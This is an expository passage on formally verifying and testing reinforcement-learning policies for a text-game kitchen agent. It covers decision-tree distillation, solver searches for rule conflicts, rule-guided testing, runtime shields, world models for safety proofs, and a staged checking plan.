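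The verifier follows whole regions of states instead of single runs. It begins with all possible starting states, divides them wherever the tree would choose different actions, and calculates where each piece goes next. If no piece enters a forbidden region within a given number of steps, the tree is proven safe for those steps. Because the calculation slightly enlarges the pieces, the verifier can also report a safe tree as unsafe.

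König and colleagues also retrained their trees by starting half of the practice runs from the places where the proof had failed. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a tree that provably succeeds from every starting position within 200 steps, compared with 46 of 60 when they used only ordinary practice runs. In cart-pole, the proofs went from covering an average of 64 steps to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory.

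Better software can extend these limits but not remove them. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) that no algorithm can decide the safety of every system controlled by a decision tree, even if the system moves in the simplest way. The problem becomes solvable when the number of steps is fixed, but it is still very hard in the worst case.

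### Which policy the proof covers

A proof about a tree doesn't carry over to the network it copied, so it covers the agent's decisions only if the tree replaces the network. In the simplified Pong, the solver found a game that the tree lost but the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Even if a tree had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing with the action pruner at each step, independently of the other steps, about 18 per cent of 20-step runs would include a step where they differed.

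An exact copy is the exception, because a proof about the copy also holds for the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a way to convert some networks into trees that always give the same output, and reports tests on two small control tasks. The method would need adapting for the pruner, because the pruner is a graph network whose input changes size from state to state.

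Developers can also try to verify a network directly, for example by searching for any state in which the pruner outputs "prepare" while an ingredient is still whole. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares many tools for such searches, but graph networks are not among the network types it lists. The worst-case running time of these searches also grows exponentially with network size.

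Simpler networks are much quicker to verify. Kohler and colleagues used a solver to answer 500 random questions per task about whether a network could choose certain actions in certain states, and the time it needed fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. They did not compare networks with trees, because the two need different software. For the same reason, they object to Bastani and colleagues' comparison, in which checking a tree took about 3 seconds per state and checking a network took between 12 seconds and more than an hour. The evidence that small models are quick to verify is therefore stronger than the evidence that trees are quicker to verify than networks of similar size.

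### Searching for conflicts and gaps

If the rules are already readable, a solver can look for faults in them without running the agent. Siala and colleagues used this procedure to measure negative overlap. For each pair of rules with different outputs, the solver looks for an input that satisfies

B ∧ L₁ ∧ L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the conditions of the two rules, ∧ means "and", and B is background knowledge, the facts that hold for every possible input. Any solution is an input on which the rules conflict. One more search finds gaps, where ¬ means "not":

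B ∧ ¬L₁ ∧ ¬L₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Lᵣ

A solution to this is an input that none of the r rules covers.

For the two invented rules for choosing between cutting and cooking, the first search would find a raw, uncut potato that needs both slicing and frying. The second would find a potato that is already sliced and fried, so the designers would need a third rule for preparing the meal. Searching for conflicts is practical for much larger sets. In Siala and colleagues' experiments with the program Orange, finding all the conflicts took 76 seconds on average for sets of about 175 rules, not counting those that hit the time limit.

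A similar search can check the action selector for ties instead of conflicts. For a single potato, the "cut" rule depends on six edges: whether the player holds it, whether it belongs to the recipe, whether it is uncut, and whether it needs slicing, dicing or chopping. Each edge can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. One cut ranks above the others only if exactly one of the three "needs" edges is present, as in 24 of the combinations. The other 40 produce a tie.

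All 40 ties disappear if the designer adds to B that the recipe requires exactly one kind of cut. That assumption is reasonable when the graph is accurate and the potato is due to be cut, but a graph built by a neural network might contain two "needs" edges or none. A false statement in B can hide a real fault, and the solver can't detect that the statement is false. Leaving out a true statement is less dangerous because it only produces false alarms.

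### Testing a policy with its own rules

Developers can also look for faults by changing the agent's actions and seeing whether it performs better. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* describes LEGIBLE, a method that works this way. It extracts rules from a trained network's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in Pac-Man. People supply relations that should hold in the game, for instance that rotating everything by 90 degrees should also rotate the correct move. LEGIBLE uses these relations to generate matching rules for east, south and west.

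The agent then plays with these rules in force. If its score rises significantly, it had learned the right behaviour for one direction but not for all. In one Pac-Man level, the network had learned to avoid walls in some directions only when extra conditions held, so it sometimes wasted moves walking into them.

In the Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16 per cent of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 5 to 16 per cent in five driving tasks. The 5 per cent figure is weak evidence, because the statistical test could flag up to 5 per cent of useless rule sets by chance. In three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than rules based on human knowledge.

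The researchers also combined the rules that had helped. The table shows average rewards for some of the tasks.

| Task | Original policy | With rules enforced | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The rules improved the average reward in all 11 tasks, and by more than extra training did. But the method can reveal faults without showing that none remain. It also uses the reward to define better play, so in Kangaroo a rule for punching more monkeys could count as an improvement.

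The kitchen agent has useful symmetries too. If a tester replaces "potato" with "carrot" throughout a graph, the pruner should output the same action type. If the tester rotates the map 90 degrees clockwise, "go north" should become "go east". The tester only needs to know how the action should change, not which action is best.

### Blocking actions while the agent runs

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent performs it and blocks any that would violate a stated property. Developers don't need to understand the policy to build one. For the kitchen agent, the property could be that the agent never cuts or cooks food in a way the recipe doesn't require. Before each such action, the shield would look for the matching "needs" edge. If the edge were missing, the agent would try its next choice. If every action of that type failed the check, the agent would move on to the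 pruner's next most probable type.

A shield would prevent some of the selector's worst mistakes. If the player holds only a carrot that the recipe doesn't mention and the pruner outputs "cut", the selector has to cut the carrot, but a shield would block all three cuts. Suppose the pruner is right at 97 per cent of steps, as in the earlier calculation, and the shield makes nine out of ten of its errors harmless. The chance of getting through 20 steps without a harmful error would then rise from 54 to about 94 per cent.

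Checking one action at a time is enough for this property because a wrong cut ends the game immediately. A car has to brake well before it reaches an obstacle, so its shield needs a model of how the car moves to predict several steps ahead. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in settings with a limited number of distinct states and actions. A real kitchen, unlike the cooking games, is not such a setting.

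König and colleagues point out that a shield must itself be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the agent is in use. The kitchen shield would be easy to verify, but it would use the same graph as the selector. If the graph wrongly contained (potato, needs, diced), the shield would allow the agent to dice the potato. It also wouldn't ensure that the agent finishes the meal, since an agent that does nothing never makes a wrong cut.

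### A proof needs a model of the environment

An agent's behaviour depends on its policy and on how the environment responds:

next state = f(state, action chosen by the policy)

A solver can read the policy because it is a program, but someone has to write down f, which stands for the rest of the world, before the solver can prove anything about what will happen. Bastani and colleagues' proof for simplified Pong assumes that the ball moves without friction and that its vertical speed never drops below a certain value. Because the proof covers the policy and the game together, they could fix the losing game by lengthening the paddle, without changing the policy. For the Atari version of Pong they had no model of the game, so they could not prove that their tree wins. They could only show that small changes to certain states would not change its action.

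David Dalrymple and colleagues make the general case for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that developers provide a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof would cover rare failures that testing is likely to miss, like the one that occurred from 12 of 100 million starting positions.

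But accurate models are scarce. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume known or closely approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances, inaccurate models and changing conditions. Developers can use a looser model that allows for many possible environments, but they may then be unable to prove anything useful. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that a robot will be safe in any home. The objection is much weaker for the cooking games, because TextWorld's program defines exactly what each action does.

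Writing the proof is becoming easier. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because a small, trustworthy program can check each proof and reject invalid ones. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that language models wrote verified code for 27 per cent of tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, all languages for machine-checked proofs. On Dafny verification, a related task, their success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

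Such proofs still cover only the properties that someone chose. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't rule out a wrong answer. A language model could easily prove that the action selector always returns an action with the highest score, but that proof would be valid even if the miner had learned to favour dicing when the recipe requires slicing. A person has to think of a more useful theorem, such as that the agent never makes a cut the recipe doesn't require.

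### A checking plan for the kitchen agent

Together, these methods can test most of the assumptions behind the claim that the agent will cut correctly and finish its meals in new kitchens.

| Assumption | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The correct cut always scores highest | Solver search for ties and wrong winners, repeated for each level's rules | Whether the graph is accurate |
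| The pruner chooses the right action type | Thousands of new games, with a log of the first harmful choice in each failure | Kitchens unlike those the generator makes |
| The agent can find its way | The same games with the map turned | Larger maps and longer routes |
| The edges are true and complete | Comparison with TextWorld's own graph, with a separate count for "needs" edges | Places where no true graph exists |
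| The game offers the correct cut | A program that looks for the required cut among the available actions | How to get the knife or ingredient that is missing |
| Words and conventions stay the same | Review by someone who knows the new kitchen, followed by trial runs | Differences that nobody notices |

The solver search should come first because it takes little compute and doesn't involve the network. The developer would start by assuming that the graph is accurate and that each ingredient needs at most one kind of cut, then remove these assumptions one at a time to see which ones the rule depends on.

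The developer can next test the agent on more new games. Mu and colleagues used 20 test games per level, but the generator can produce many more. If an agent wins 1,000 in a row, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most 0.3 per cent of new games, compared with 14 per cent after 20 wins. For level 1, the developer can also compare the pruner with the hand-written policy that they used as an alternative teacher. The two may disagree harmlessly, for example about whether to fetch the carrot before slicing the potato, so the developer should count only choices that lose points.

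The agent will fail often on levels 3 and 4, and the developer can use the log to see where it goes wrong. If most failures begin with a wrong turn, the developer can rotate the level 3 training maps, on which the agent now scores 100. A large drop in score would be strong evidence that the agent memorised routes. If the agent often prepares the meal too early, a shield can block "prepare" until every ingredient is ready.

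If the pruner still makes mistakes, the developer can replace it with a tree trained using VIPER. The tree should copy the teacher, because copying the pruner could reproduce its errors. The teacher is a deep Q-network, so it already provides the estimates VIPER needs for its weights. But someone would have to turn each graph into a fixed list of facts, such as "the player holds a recipe ingredient that is still uncut". If the tree plays well enough, a solver can check it and the selector together against TextWorld's rules for a set number of steps.

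If an agent builds its own graph, the developer would also compare that graph with TextWorld's and count errors in the "needs" edges separately, because those edges determine which cut to make.

Before the agent moves to a kitchen that someone else designed, a person who knows that kitchen should check what every relation means and the order of steps in its recipes. If potatoes there must be boiled before slicing, the earlier proofs will still hold for the old kitchen, but the agent will slice the potato too soon in the new one.
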